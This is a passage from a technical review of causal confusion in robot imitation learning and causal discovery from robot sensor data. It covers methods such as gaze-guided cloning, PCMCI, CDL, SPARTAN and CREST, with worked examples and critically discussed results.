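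Their algorithm also begins with an autoencoder that turns each image into a few numbers. For each number, it looks for a state variable, such as the angle of a pole, that passes two tests. First, the variable must be statistically dependent on the number at the first time step. Second, the variable's value at that step must be statistically dependent on at least one of the expert's actions within the next H steps. If no state variable passes both tests, the algorithm masks the number permanently. For example, a brake light at the first step reflects what happened before the recording, so it should be independent of a randomly chosen starting position, and the algorithm would mask it.

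Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the algorithm never masks an observation that influences the expert, given unlimited demonstrations and four assumptions:

- The causal graph is the same at every time step.
- The expert responds only to observations that reflect the underlying state.
- The expert responds within H steps.
- The probability distributions are smooth enough for the statistical test to work.

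The guarantee runs in one direction only, so a misleading observation may survive.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. A coloured square or a moving dot in the corner of the image showed the previous action. The masked policy did much better than plain cloning in both tasks. On the pole task, it performed nearly as well as a policy for which they had covered the corner by hand. A gap remained on the reaching task, probably because the autoencoder had not fully separated the dot from the arm.

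The method could work in the cup-and-bowl case if someone placed the two objects independently and recorded both positions. The expert's movements would then be unrelated to the bowl's position, so the algorithm would mask the bowl. But this requires someone to think of moving the bowl. Having few demonstrations also weakens the guarantee, because a dependence test on ten starting states can easily miss a real effect, and the algorithm would then mask something the expert uses.

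### Removing the previous action

A designer who already knows the misleading cue doesn't need to search for it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, target the previous action, which they consider the most common such cue. A single image doesn't show how fast things are moving, so designers often give a policy several recent frames. The network can infer the previous action from those frames and repeat it, which fails in the same way as relying on the brake light.

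To check that this happens, they predicted each action from the nine before it. On Hopper, the error was eight times smaller for a cloned policy than for the expert, so the clone's behaviour was much more repetitive. Cloned policies were also more repetitive than the experts on the five other simulated robots they tried, to varying degrees.

Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which turns recent observations into features e, and a decoder, which turns the features into the next action aₜ. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action aₜ₋₁ from e, and the encoder is penalised when the adversary succeeds. This penalty alone would remove too much, because the previous and next actions are related and the decoder needs the information they share. The adversary therefore also receives aₜ as an input, so that the penalty pushes the encoder to discard only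 the information about aₜ₋₁ that aₜ does not already provide. An additional penalty limits the total information in the features.

The robots in the tests observed their joint positions but not their velocities. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

| Task | Expert | Cloned from two frames | With the adversary | DAgger, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,348 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 |
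| HalfCheetah | 1,336 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 |
| Walker2d | 2,428 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 |
| Hopper | 1,780 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 |
| Reacher | −10 | −64 | −54 | −15 |
| Humanoid | 4,963 | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) |

The adversary helped on all six tasks without any trial runs or further questions to the expert. De Haan and colleagues' search, with 100 interactions, scored below plain cloning on the four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run it, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of separating the inputs. On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the information penalty had about ten times plain cloning's error on held-out expert actions but earned more than twice the reward, so choosing by held-out error would again have selected the worse policy.

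DAgger did better on every task, so it is still the better choice when an expert can answer a thousand queries. The adversarial method's gains were also not significant when the policy worked from images. And since the method removes only excess information about the previous action, it would not stop a policy from relying on other wrong cues, such as the bowl next to the cup.

### Recording where people look

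Where demonstrators look may reveal what guided their actions, without any extra effort from them. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes and driving in CARLA for 71 minutes. The researchers chose ten driving tasks that seemed likely to cause causal confusion and collected 20 demonstrations of each.

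GABRIL turns the gaze into a mask for each frame. It places a bright spot where the person is looking and adds fainter spots for the gaze in nearby frames, both earlier and later, because people look at things shortly before they act on them. The policy's image encoder produces a map of how active each region is. Training minimises the usual cloning loss plus a second term:

L = L_BC + λ · (mean squared difference between the activity map and the gaze mask)

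In use, the policy needs no eye tracker.

The method assumes that changing an irrelevant part of the scene would not change where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy is robust to such changes if this assumption holds and the encoder's features can be recovered from the gaze mask alone. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice, so the case for GABRIL rests on the experiments. People get distracted, and a policy given only the location of the expert's gaze, and not what was there, could hardly play the game.

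The next table shows the average improvement over behaviour cloning across the 15 games, with eight training runs per game. GRIL trains the network to predict the gaze position as well as the action. GMD uses gaze to decide which image features to drop.

| Method | Normal games | Previous action drawn on screen |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
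| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The abstract's much larger figure of 179% is a ratio between such improvements, not a rise in score. GABRIL's advantage is clearest when there is an obvious wrong cue, but the cue still lowers its score. In the game Qbert, drawing the previous action on the screen reduced behaviour cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597 and GABRIL's from 9,306 to 5,840. In CARLA, using gaze improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and by 8.5% on new ones. Each of those figures comes from a single trained model, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

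Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that GABRIL isn't designed for the copycat problem, since a gaze mask marks places in an image but doesn't show which past frames to ignore. The mask also can't separate two cues in the same place, such as the shape and colour of one cup.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a physical two-armed robot and to VLAs. Operators controlled the robot while watching its camera feed on an eye-tracking screen. Twenty people each gave 15 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks, 12,000 in all. Since the operator saw one camera at a time and the policy uses three, the system calculates where each gaze point would fall in the other two views. Training then pushes the policy's attention towards those places.

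Gaze training raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6% across 18 tasks, with 100 trials on each, and no task got worse. Half of the trials repeated the conditions of the demonstrations, and the other half moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. Success rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in familiar scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in altered ones. The alterations therefore lowered success by about as much with gaze training (16.5 percentage points) as without it (15.5). Gaze training made the policy better at the tasks in general, but these figures don't show that the policy relied less on wrong cues. Each task also had 300 demonstrations, so the results provide little evidence about very small datasets.

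Further tests on six of the tasks show that the method is sensitive to the weight on the gaze term and the source of the gaze data. Success averaged 59.5% without gaze and 73.5% with a weight of 0.001. It fell to 58.0% with a weight of 0.01, slightly below the baseline, and to 38.0% with a weight of 10. Gaze predicted by an off-the-shelf model gave 67.2%, a little over half of the gain from real gaze, while directing attention to the centre of the image gave 55.5%.

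The result for predicted gaze suggests that some of the human effort is avoidable. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) replaces human annotation with maps of important regions from a vision-language model. *ActGaze* (2026) alters parts of the image, measures how much the policy's action changes, and trains the policy to attend to the parts that mattered. This improved performance on four high-precision tasks with a real robot. However, the initial policy's biases can persist. If a policy had learned to reach beside the bowl, its action would change strongly when the bowl was altered, so the method would mark the bowl as important.

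### Asking people to mark and name objects

Dai and colleagues ask the demonstrator which objects matter. Before a demonstration, the person sticks small printed markers on these objects, and the robot's camera tracks the markers' positions. During the demonstration, the person also says what matters, for instance "look at the light on the coffee machine". A segmentation model finds the marked and named objects in each image, and the system blacks out everything else.

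CIVIL trains in two phases. In the first, an encoder turns the blacked-out images into features, and a policy turns the features into actions. Some of the features must reproduce the marker positions. The rest can capture anything else that helps predict the person's action, such as whether a light is on. In the second phase, another encoder learns to produce the same features from the complete images, so the robot needs no markers, speech or segmentation model when it works alone. The system also paints the markers out of the training images so that the policy can't learn to rely on them.

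The simulated tests used 10 to 120 demonstrations, with ten training runs for each setting. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the centre, while every baseline succeeded less than 20% of the time. The baselines included plain cloning, methods that divide the image into objects, and a fine-tuned vision-language encoder. The gap was smaller for familiar positions, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the baselines more than 50%. But CIVIL had also received scenes of randomly placed objects, labelled with the objects' positions but not with actions, so its second encoder had probably seen labelled examples of the block in the centre.

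For the tests on a real arm, Dai and colleagues built a wrong cue into each of four tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cue present only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | 20 | A tomato can beside the vegetables, a sauce bottle beside the meat |
| Press a red button | 10 | A yellow cup behind the button |
| Pick up a cup | 20 | A bowl in front of the cup |
| Pull a bowl to the centre | 20 | A plastic aubergine in the bowl, a carrot in front of it |

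CIVIL did best on all four. A method that conditions its image features on the spoken instruction came second. Another method, which received cut-out images of the relevant objects, succeeded less than 15% of the time. It had to find the objects again during each run, often lost them when the gripper touched them, and also kept features from the whole image. Evidently, identifying the relevant objects is not enough if the policy still receives the rest of the image.

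Marking and naming take time that a teacher could spend on more demonstrations, so Dai and colleagues compared the two uses of that time. Ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes teaching with markers and speech and five minutes without. Each person gave about 9 demonstrations with the cues and 11 without. The researchers pooled the data, then trained CIVIL on 13 demonstrations with cues and behaviour cloning on 15 without, each equivalent to seven minutes of teaching. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests and behaviour cloning in about 40%.

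This is good evidence that the markers are worth the time, but the comparison involved only nine test arrangements and three training runs, and eight of the ten people had worked with robots before. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing wrong cues. The cup always started in the same place, yet behaviour cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The cloned policy could have been responding to clutter, or it could have been imprecise, and the marker positions would help with either problem.

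CIVIL's first phase hides from the policy any relevant object the teacher forgets to mention, and keeps in view any irrelevant one the teacher names. Marking a cup also doesn't show which of its properties matter. One remedy is to vary the appearance of the relevant objects as well as the background in the training images. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) does this for agricultural robots, using knowledge of the task. Dai and colleagues warn that varying colours can backfire if the person wants the robot to choose objects by colour.

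### Hidden causes and cues that matter only sometimes

These methods all help a policy choose among its inputs, but they can't supply a cause the robot never observed. In one of Tagor and colleagues' mazes, a humanoid robot can't measure its own speed and has only a vibration reading, which a tremor disturbs. Policies that use the reading stumble when the tremor changes direction. Trial runs would expose the problem only if the tremor changed during them, and a person asked to mark what matters might well choose the vibration sensor. The method in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) instead uses noisy measurements as stand-ins for the hidden state, and under its assumptions can recover the expert's policy from recordings alone.

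An input can also be useful in some states and misleading in others. The bowl is irrelevant while the arm has a clear path to the cup, but it matters when it blocks that path. De Haan and colleagues' search and Pfrommer and colleagues' algorithm each produce one mask for the whole task, so they must either keep the bowl everywhere or remove it everywhere. Gaze and speech can change from moment to moment, so they can signal when the bowl matters, provided that it blocks the path in some of the demonstrations. *What Matters, When?* (2026) diagnoses which visual cue misleads a policy, which object the policy gets wrong as a result, and when the error begins to affect its behaviour, and bases its corrections on that diagnosis.

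## Learning which variables drive a robot's environment

The remedies described so far concern the causes of an expert's action. A robot that plans for itself needs a different causal graph, which shows how its surroundings change. For instance, it needs to know whether pushing one block will also move the block behind it. Inferring such a graph from data is called causal discovery.

Time order makes it easier for a robot to learn which variables drive its environment. A correlation between two columns of survey answers could reflect causation in either direction, but a robot's sensor readings carry timestamps, and a cause can't come after its effect. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on time series, credits Granger with popularising causal discovery based on this principle. If every cause precedes its effect by at least one time step, the direction of any possible causal link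 is known, and the robot only has to learn which links exist.

### Independence tests on sensor recordings

Some methods work directly on recordings and draw an arrow between two variables if they are still related after controlling for the others. Several robotics methods of this kind build on PCMCI, which Runge, Nowack and colleagues developed with climate data in mind (*Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, 2017).

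In an invented example, a robot tows a trolley on an elastic rope. It records its own speed V, the vibration of its body B and the trolley's speed T:

Vₜ = 0.8 Vₜ₋₁ + noise

Bₜ = Vₜ₋₁ + noise

Tₜ = Vₜ₋₂ + noise

The noise terms are independent, and V, the noise in B and the noise in T each have a variance of 1. Vibration has no effect on the trolley, but Bₜ₋₁ and Tₜ have a correlation of 0.5 because both depend on the robot's speed at step t−2.

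PCMCI's first step shortlists possible causes for each variable. With a maximum delay of three time steps, the trolley's speed has nine candidates, namely the last three values of each variable. The shortlisting proceeds in rounds:

1. Drop every candidate that has no correlation with Tₜ. Here they all have some, because the robot's speed changes slowly.
2. Hold the strongest candidate fixed and drop those that no longer correlate with Tₜ. The strongest is Vₜ₋₂, with a correlation of 0.71, and the other eight all go.
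3. If several candidates remain, hold the two strongest fixed, then the three strongest, and so on until there is nothing left to test.

The threshold in these rounds is lenient, so with real data a few irrelevant candidates usually stay on the shortlist. In the ideal case, the shortlist is Vₜ₋₂ for the trolley, Vₜ₋₁ for the vibration and Vₜ₋₁ for the robot's own speed.

The second step tests each possible arrow, from X at a delay of τ to Y, with both shortlists held fixed:

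Xₜ₋τ ⊥ Yₜ | shortlist(Yₜ) without Xₜ₋τ, shortlist(Xₜ₋τ)

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and PCMCI draws an arrow if the data contradict the independence. When it tests for an arrow from vibration to the trolley, it holds Vₜ₋₂ fixed, finds zero remaining correlation and draws no arrow. When it tests for an arrow from the robot's speed to the trolley, it holds Vₜ₋₃ fixed and finds a correlation of 0.51. Including the supposed cause's shortlist in the test accounts for slow-changing variables, whose successive readings largely repeat each other. A test that treats those readings as separate evidence reports too many links.

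Holding all past values fixed would lower the correlation between the robot's speed and the trolley's to 0.39, since the vibration reading and the neighbouring speeds already contain much of the same information. Weaker correlations take more data to detect. Runge and colleagues demonstrated this with 468 months of temperatures from the tropical Pacific and British Columbia, where the Pacific temperatures are known to influence the Canadian ones. They added an artificial third variable and held all past values fixed. The test found the true link in 85% of trials when the extra variable was unrelated to the Pacific, but in only 53% when the Pacific drove it. Adding another six irrelevant variables reduced this to 40%.

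*From Continual Learning to Causal Discovery in Robotics* (2023) identifies robots' limited onboard computing as an obstacle to causal discovery. *Enhancing Causal Discovery from Robot Sensor Data in Dynamic Scenarios* (Castri, Mghames and colleagues, 2023) presents F-PCMCI, which discards unneeded variables before running PCMCI. It selects variables using transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's past reduces uncertainty about another's next value beyond what the other's own past provides. The paper reports that F-PCMCI was more accurate and faster than PCMCI on a toy problem, synthetic brain data and recorded human trajectories. A poster, *Efficient Causal Discovery for Robotics Applications* (Castri, Mghames and Bellotto, 2023), gives running times of 17 minutes 33 seconds for F-PCMCI and 79 minutes 45 seconds for PCMCI.

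J-PCMCI+ can combine recordings from several settings. It assumes that context variables, such as the time of day, may influence the system but aren't influenced by it. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2026) uses it to learn how time and place affect crowding along a robot's route.

PCMCI also assumes that the recording includes every common cause. A variant, LPCMCI, drops this assumption but leaves more arrows undecided. *CAnDOIT* (Castri, Mghames and colleagues, 2024) extends LPCMCI to use experimental data alongside ordinary recordings. For example, if the towing robot shook its own body at random and the trolley didn't respond, that would rule out an arrow from vibration to trolley, even if there were hidden factors. Castri and colleagues found that experimental data made the graphs more accurate on randomly generated models and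 a robot-manipulation benchmark.

### Leaving out an input and measuring the loss

A robot that is learning a world model anyway can get the causal graph from it. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a room with two doors and a clock. An ordinary world model predicts the angle of door A from everything in the room, so its prediction can go wrong when door B is at an unfamiliar angle or the clock shows an unfamiliar time. The paper's method, CDL, keeps an arrow from one variable to another only if leaving out the first makes predictions of the second worse.

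The measure of "worse" is conditional mutual information. For variable i at one step and variable j at the next, with s for the full state and a for the action, it is:

CMI(i → j) = E[ log p(sʲₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ) − log p(sʲₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ without sⁱₜ) ]

CDL draws the arrow if this average exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model predicts a block's next position with a normally distributed error, and leaving out the gripper's position doubles the error's standard deviation. The CMI is then log 2, or about 0.69. Leaving out the clock would not change the error, so the CMI would be zero.

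Comparing every pair in this way would normally require a separate network for each pair, but CDL uses one network per predicted variable. The network turns each input into a list of features, takes the largest value at each position across the inputs, and predicts from the result. Setting an input's features to minus infinity removes that input, because its features can then never be the largest.

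Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per arrow is enough, on these assumptions:

- The state contains everything relevant to the next step.
- Each variable influences its own next value.
- No variable influences another within the same time step.
- Given the current state and action, the next values of the variables are independent of one another.
- The data contain exactly the independences that the graph implies. The claim that they contain no others is called faithfulness.

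CDL was tested on a simulated robot arm at a table with a movable block, a fixed block, a block that drifted at random and three drifting markers that the arm could not touch. The state had 23 variables, so the causal graph had 552 possible arrows, including those from the action. The paper's text gives 1.8 million training transitions, but a table in the appendix gives 28.8 million. The comparison method, Reg, learns a graph by penalising the number of inputs.

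| Measure | CDL | Reg |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows classified correctly | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| Share of drawn arrows that were real (precision) | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Share of real arrows found (recall) | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Together, the reported rates imply about 135 real arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have scored about 75% accuracy. CDL's 90.2% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. CDL found roughly 83 of the real arrows and was better at avoiding false ones, drawing only one or two per run. It mostly missed the influence of the fixed and drifting blocks, which the arm rarely touched.

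The comparison is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold for each run that best reproduced the true graph, which nobody has for a real robot. Reg scored higher, 0.89 to 0.81, on the area under the ROC curve, a standard summary of performance across all thresholds.

Even an incomplete graph was useful for prediction. When the researchers moved the markers to positions outside the training range, models that used every input became much worse at predicting the other variables. CDL's predictions became slightly worse in only one of three runs, in which it had wrongly linked a variable to a marker.

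The graph also shows which variables a planner can ignore. CDL keeps those that the robot can influence and those that affect the results of its actions, such as an obstacle. It drops the rest, including the markers. With this shorter state, the arm learned to lift and stack blocks in fewer attempts than with the full state. The shorter state doesn't work for a task that depends on a variable CDL dropped, such as the time when the robot must open a door at one o'clock. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the state can also still be too long, because many tasks involve only a few of the things a robot can move. The follow-up method therefore also learns which variables affect the reward, and keeps only those the task needs.

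### Arrows that exist only on contact

CDL misses some arrows because CMI is an average over all the data, and a gripper affects a block only when they touch. If the gripper's position matters in one step out of a hundred, the 0.69 in the earlier illustration shrinks to about 0.007, too low to pass a threshold of 0.01. Lowering the threshold lets in false arrows. Even without false arrows, a graph that included every possible contact would connect almost everything. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in a grid world where heavy objects push lighter ones. Any object could block any other, so the correct graph contained every arrow, and CDL had no advantage over an ordinary model.

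A local causal graph contains only the arrows that are active in the current situation. It keeps the complete graph's arrow from i to j only if, within a small range of states around the present one, i provides information about the next value of j that j's other causes do not. Two billiard balls at opposite ends of a table have no arrow between them, but gain one when they are about to collide.

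One way to learn causal graphs that change over time is to divide the recording into regimes. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) starts by assigning time steps to regimes at random, then alternates between running PCMCI on each regime's data and improving the assignment. This suits a system with a few lasting regimes better than objects on a table, where every combination of contacts would need its own regime.

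*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) instead computes a new graph at every step. The model is a transformer that represents each object by one token and predicts the object's next state. In a transformer, attention determines how much each token draws on the others. SPARTAN makes this a yes-or-no choice. It computes the probability of an arrow from object j to object i based on their current states, then uses that probability to sample a 0 or a 1. A 0 blocks all information from j to i in that layer.

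Information could still travel from j to i through a third object in another layer, so SPARTAN counts all the routes. If Aˡ is the table of zeros and ones in layer l and I is the identity matrix, the number of routes through L layers is:

Ā = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

The local graph has an arrow from j to i if the corresponding entry of Ā is at least 1. Training minimises the expected number of routes while keeping the prediction error no higher than that of a model with all connections open. It therefore keeps an arrow only if removing it would make predictions worse. Ordinary transformer training does not penalise attention to irrelevant objects, so the attention weights are unreliable evidence of causes.

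Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on a version of Pong, on CREATE (a two-dimensional physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons) and on real traffic recordings from Waymo. The "graph error" in the next table is the average number of arrows that differ from the reference graph. Lower values are better throughout, and the prediction errors can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Pong: prediction | Pong: graph error | CREATE: prediction | CREATE: graph error | Traffic: prediction | Traffic: graph error |
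|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 246.6 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 265.5 | 6.29 | 0.51 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 277.4 | 8.77 | – | – |

SPARTAN's graphs were much closer to the true graphs than the ordinary transformer's, even though the researchers chose the attention threshold that suited the ordinary transformer best. The two models had nearly the same prediction error, so one could not have told from it which had the better graph. The difference in graphs mattered when the researchers deleted objects that had no influence on the prediction. In CREATE, this changed the ordinary transformer's error by 138% and the fixed-graph model's by 74%, while SPARTAN's changed least.

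The Waymo result is weaker evidence because its reference graphs are people's judgements of which vehicles mattered. In the two simulations, SPARTAN received the exact outline of every object. Lei and colleagues do not prove that their training finds the right local graph, and none of the tests involved a robot arm. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies local graphs to manipulation by making the graph depend on the action being considered, so the model includes different contacts for a grasp than for a push.

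Local graphs also carry a risk that fixed ones don't, because the model selects the arrows from the current state and may select the wrong ones when that state is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues compared CDL with a method that picks one cause per object according to the situation. In a simulated task with ten coloured objects, that method predicted 88.0% of colours correctly with familiar values, but only 35.7% when irrelevant variables took unfamiliar values. CDL scored 97.3% in both cases. The test exaggerates the problem, since some objects had several causes and the other method could use only one.

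### Planning with a distribution over graphs

When the data can't determine the graph, a planner can work with several. Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, give each possible arrow its own probability. Their system, CADY, first trains a network that predicts the next state from all the inputs. It then uses integrated gradients, a technique for explaining neural networks, to measure how much each input contributes to each output:

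contribution of i to j = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂Mⱼ(αx)/∂xᵢ dα

Here M is the network and x is its input. The formula adds up the output's sensitivity to input i as all the inputs grow from zero to their actual values. CADY rescales the contributions into probabilities between 0.02 and 0.98. It then trains a second network, drawing a new random graph for every prediction and hiding the features whose arrows are missing from that graph. A planner tests many action sequences in this model and so takes many graphs into account.

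The robots were a simulated cart that balances a pole, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a target, and the Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle. The six baselines were CDL, Reg, three reinforcement-learning algorithms that don't model the dynamics (PPO, SAC and TD3), and PETS, which plans with an ensemble of neural networks. PETS performed best of the six, so it is the only baseline in most of the later comparisons.

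Noisy sensors reduced performance less with CADY than with PETS, and the difference was 1.2 percentage points on the cart and 13 on the arm. When one sensor froze partway through, the differences were 1.6 and 6.1 points. The Jackal drove two simulated missions with increasing noise in its estimated position. It completed the first in 85.7% of trials with CADY and 55.7% with PETS, and the second, a steep climb, in 27% with CADY and 2.8% with PETS. CADY also needed about 1/20 as much computation as PETS on the arm and less than 1/250 as much on the Jackal.

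In a further set of climbs with different planner settings and no noise, CADY succeeded 68% of the time and PETS never did. PETS succeeded more often at two of the higher noise levels, by 7% to 5% and 15% to 3%. Murillo-González and colleagues also ran CADY on a real Jackal, but they report no success rates for those runs.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to causal structure, because CADY and PETS differ in size and design as well as in their use of graphs. Replacing CADY's random graphs with a single fixed one is a more informative comparison, and it lowered performance by 3.2% on the cart and 5.8% on the arm. But hiding inputs at random can make a network more robust even if the hidden inputs have nothing to do with causes, as with OREO's random hiding of objects.

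The probabilities describe what the first network responds to. If it had learned to predict a block's motion from the block's colour, colour would get a high probability. Murillo-González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients is not a causal test and call their model "causally-informed". Treating the arrows as independent is also a simplification. The data may show that exactly one of two variables is a cause, but not which one. If each then gets a probability of one half, half of the sampled graphs will contain both arrows or neither.

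### Robots that choose their own experiments

A robot can also reduce its uncertainty by acting. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a door that opens when pushed unless it is locked. A robot that has only met locked doors would conclude that pushing has no effect. Their agent earns a reward for reaching states where it is uncertain whether many of the arrows exist. There it sets one variable at a time and checks whether the others respond. In one simulated task with unfamiliar values, it predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, compared with 48% for a version that didn't check arrows by intervention. On another task the two versions were about equal, and results varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues' robot arm earned a reward wherever a model with all inputs predicted better than one restricted to the current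 graph, a sign that an arrow was missing. The resulting graph was 90.2% accurate, compared with 89.1% when the arm chose skills at random and 88.9% when it was rewarded for prediction errors in general. With that last reward, the arm kept moving the one movable block, whose motion was hard to predict, and neglected the others.

### When discovery finds the wrong graph

**Unmeasured variables.** When the towing robot drives onto a carpet, its vibration changes at once, and the trolley slows a moment later when it reaches the carpet too. If the robot doesn't record the floor surface, PCMCI will wrongly draw an arrow from vibration to trolley speed. Arrows from the robot's own actions can be wrong for the same reason, as with the unrecorded weight in the bin example.

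A robot that brakes by locking its wheels stops in the same distance whatever its load. Extra mass makes the robot harder to stop but increases friction in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Mass and stopping distance are therefore independent in the data, which violates faithfulness, and PCMCI's first round would drop mass from the list of causes. The error would show if the robot changed to a brake with a fixed force, because it would travel further before stopping when its load was heavier.

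Determinism breaks faithfulness without any such coincidence, as it did in the MountainCar test of imitation. De Haan and colleagues point out that a constant goal has the same effect. A robot told to reach a target receives the same target at every step, so once a test holds the previous value fixed, the current one can't vary, and the test detects no arrow from the target to the expert's action. CDL has a related weakness with redundant variables. If the state lists both the arm's joint angles and the gripper position that follows from them, leaving out the gripper position doesn't make CDL's predictions worse, even if the gripper is what moves the block.

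Slow sampling can put a cause and its effect in the same time step. If a camera takes two frames a second, for example, a gripper can hit one block, and that block can hit another, between frames. In one version of Wang and colleagues' task with coloured objects, the objects form a chain, and recolouring one changes all those after it within a single time step. By the time an object's colour affects the next object, the colour recorded before the step is out of date, so the correct step-to-step graph has no arrow between neighbouring objects. CDL's 100% accuracy on this task means that it recovered that graph, not the chain. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) extends PCMCI to include arrows within a time step for such data, but time order no longer gives their direction.

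The better a feedback controller works, the less can be learned about the system it controls from data recorded during normal operation. A robot with good cruise control, for example, drives at the same speed uphill and downhill because the controller adjusts the power exactly as much as the slope requires. In the recorded data, speed is correlated with neither slope nor power, although both affect it. Holding the slope fixed doesn't help, because the power then doesn't vary either. Small random changes to the power would reveal its effect.

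**Variables extracted from pixels.** All these methods need a list of variables, which a camera doesn't supply. Suppose a gripper at position g halves its distance from zero at each step while a block at position b stays still. Neither affects the other. If an encoder represents the scene as u = g + b and v = g − b, the next value of u is 0.75u − 0.25v, and the next value of v likewise depends on u. Causal discovery would correctly find arrows in both directions between u and v, but these wouldn't show whether the gripper moves the block. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict CDL to states with few, separate variables and leave images to future work.

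**Variance and causal order in simulated benchmarks.** *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) found that in many simulated benchmarks, variables later in the causal order have higher variance. For example, if B is A plus noise and C is B plus noise, and A and each independent noise term have variance 1, then A, B and C have variances of 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order, and a baseline that did this and then ran regressions matched leading algorithms. Rescaling every variable to the same variance removed the advantage. With real sensors, the order by variance depends on the choice of units, since recording A in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000. PCMCI's correlations don't depend on units, and its arrows between time steps always point from earlier to later. The problem mainly affects methods that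 choose the direction of arrows within a time step by minimising squared prediction error.

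## Carrying causal structure from simulation to a real robot

Experiments on a physical robot are slow and can break things, so researchers often run them in a simulator, where they can change a block's colour or weight by editing a number. But no simulator matches the world exactly. Simulated friction may be too low or simulated pedestrians too predictable, and a policy that depends on such details can fail in sim-to-real transfer, when a physical robot uses what was learned in simulation.

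A common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many random variations of the simulated task so that it can handle the real one. In the causal alternative, the robot learns in simulation which variables matter, then keeps that structure but adjusts the numbers with real data. In the bin example, a simulator that made every object too slippery would give the wrong success rate for every grip, but its causal graph would still have arrows from weight and grip to success. A few hundred real lifts could supply the right rates.

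Transferring causal structure from simulation to a real robot relies on structural invariance, the assumption that the simulator and the world share a causal graph even where their probabilities differ. This assumption is weaker than Schölkopf and colleagues' proposal that most causal factors stay the same from one setting to the next, because it allows every factor to change as long as each variable keeps the same direct causes.

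A missing arrow in the causal graph is a more serious error than an extra one. If the simulator's graph has an arrow that doesn't exist in the real world, the robot can learn from real data that the variable makes no difference, and it has only wasted some data. But adjusting the graph's parameters can't add a missing arrow. For example, if the simulated bin had no wet objects, the graph might leave out wetness. The robot would then average its real success rates over wet and dry objects and grip both in the same way, however many it lifted.

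### Changing one variable at a time

*Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced CREST, an early system of this kind. It is for tasks in which the robot chooses all the settings of a movement before starting it. For example, to stack one block on another, the arm lifts the block, moves it sideways and lowers it. The policy supplies three settings, two for the horizontal movement and one for the height.

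The policy's possible inputs, called context variables, describe the scene. Each block has seven: two horizontal coordinates, a rotation, a height and three colour values. A table with ten blocks therefore has 70. CREST uses a fast, simplified simulator to find out which of them matter:

1. Draw a random scene and search for settings that complete the task in that scene.
2. Change one context variable, leave the others alone, and run the same settings again.
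3. If the task now fails, mark the variable as relevant. Do this for every variable.
4. For each relevant variable, solve the changed scene afresh and find the smallest group of settings that has to change.

Lee and colleagues built two kinds of policy from the results. The reduced network receives only the relevant variables. The partitioned network has a separate small network for each setting, each of which receives only the variables that step 4 linked to that setting. Both learn by reinforcement learning in the simplified simulator, then continue training in the target environment if necessary.

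In block stacking, geometry determines which variables matter. The held block has horizontal coordinates x₀ and z₀ and height h₀, and the block it will be placed on has x₁, z₁ and h₁. The held block must move horizontally by x₁ − x₀ and z₁ − z₀. Its centre starts h₀/2 above the table and must end at h₁ + h₀/2, so it must rise by h₁, whatever its own height. The movement therefore depends on only five of the 70 variables (x₀, z₀, x₁, z₁ and h₁), and CREST found exactly those five.

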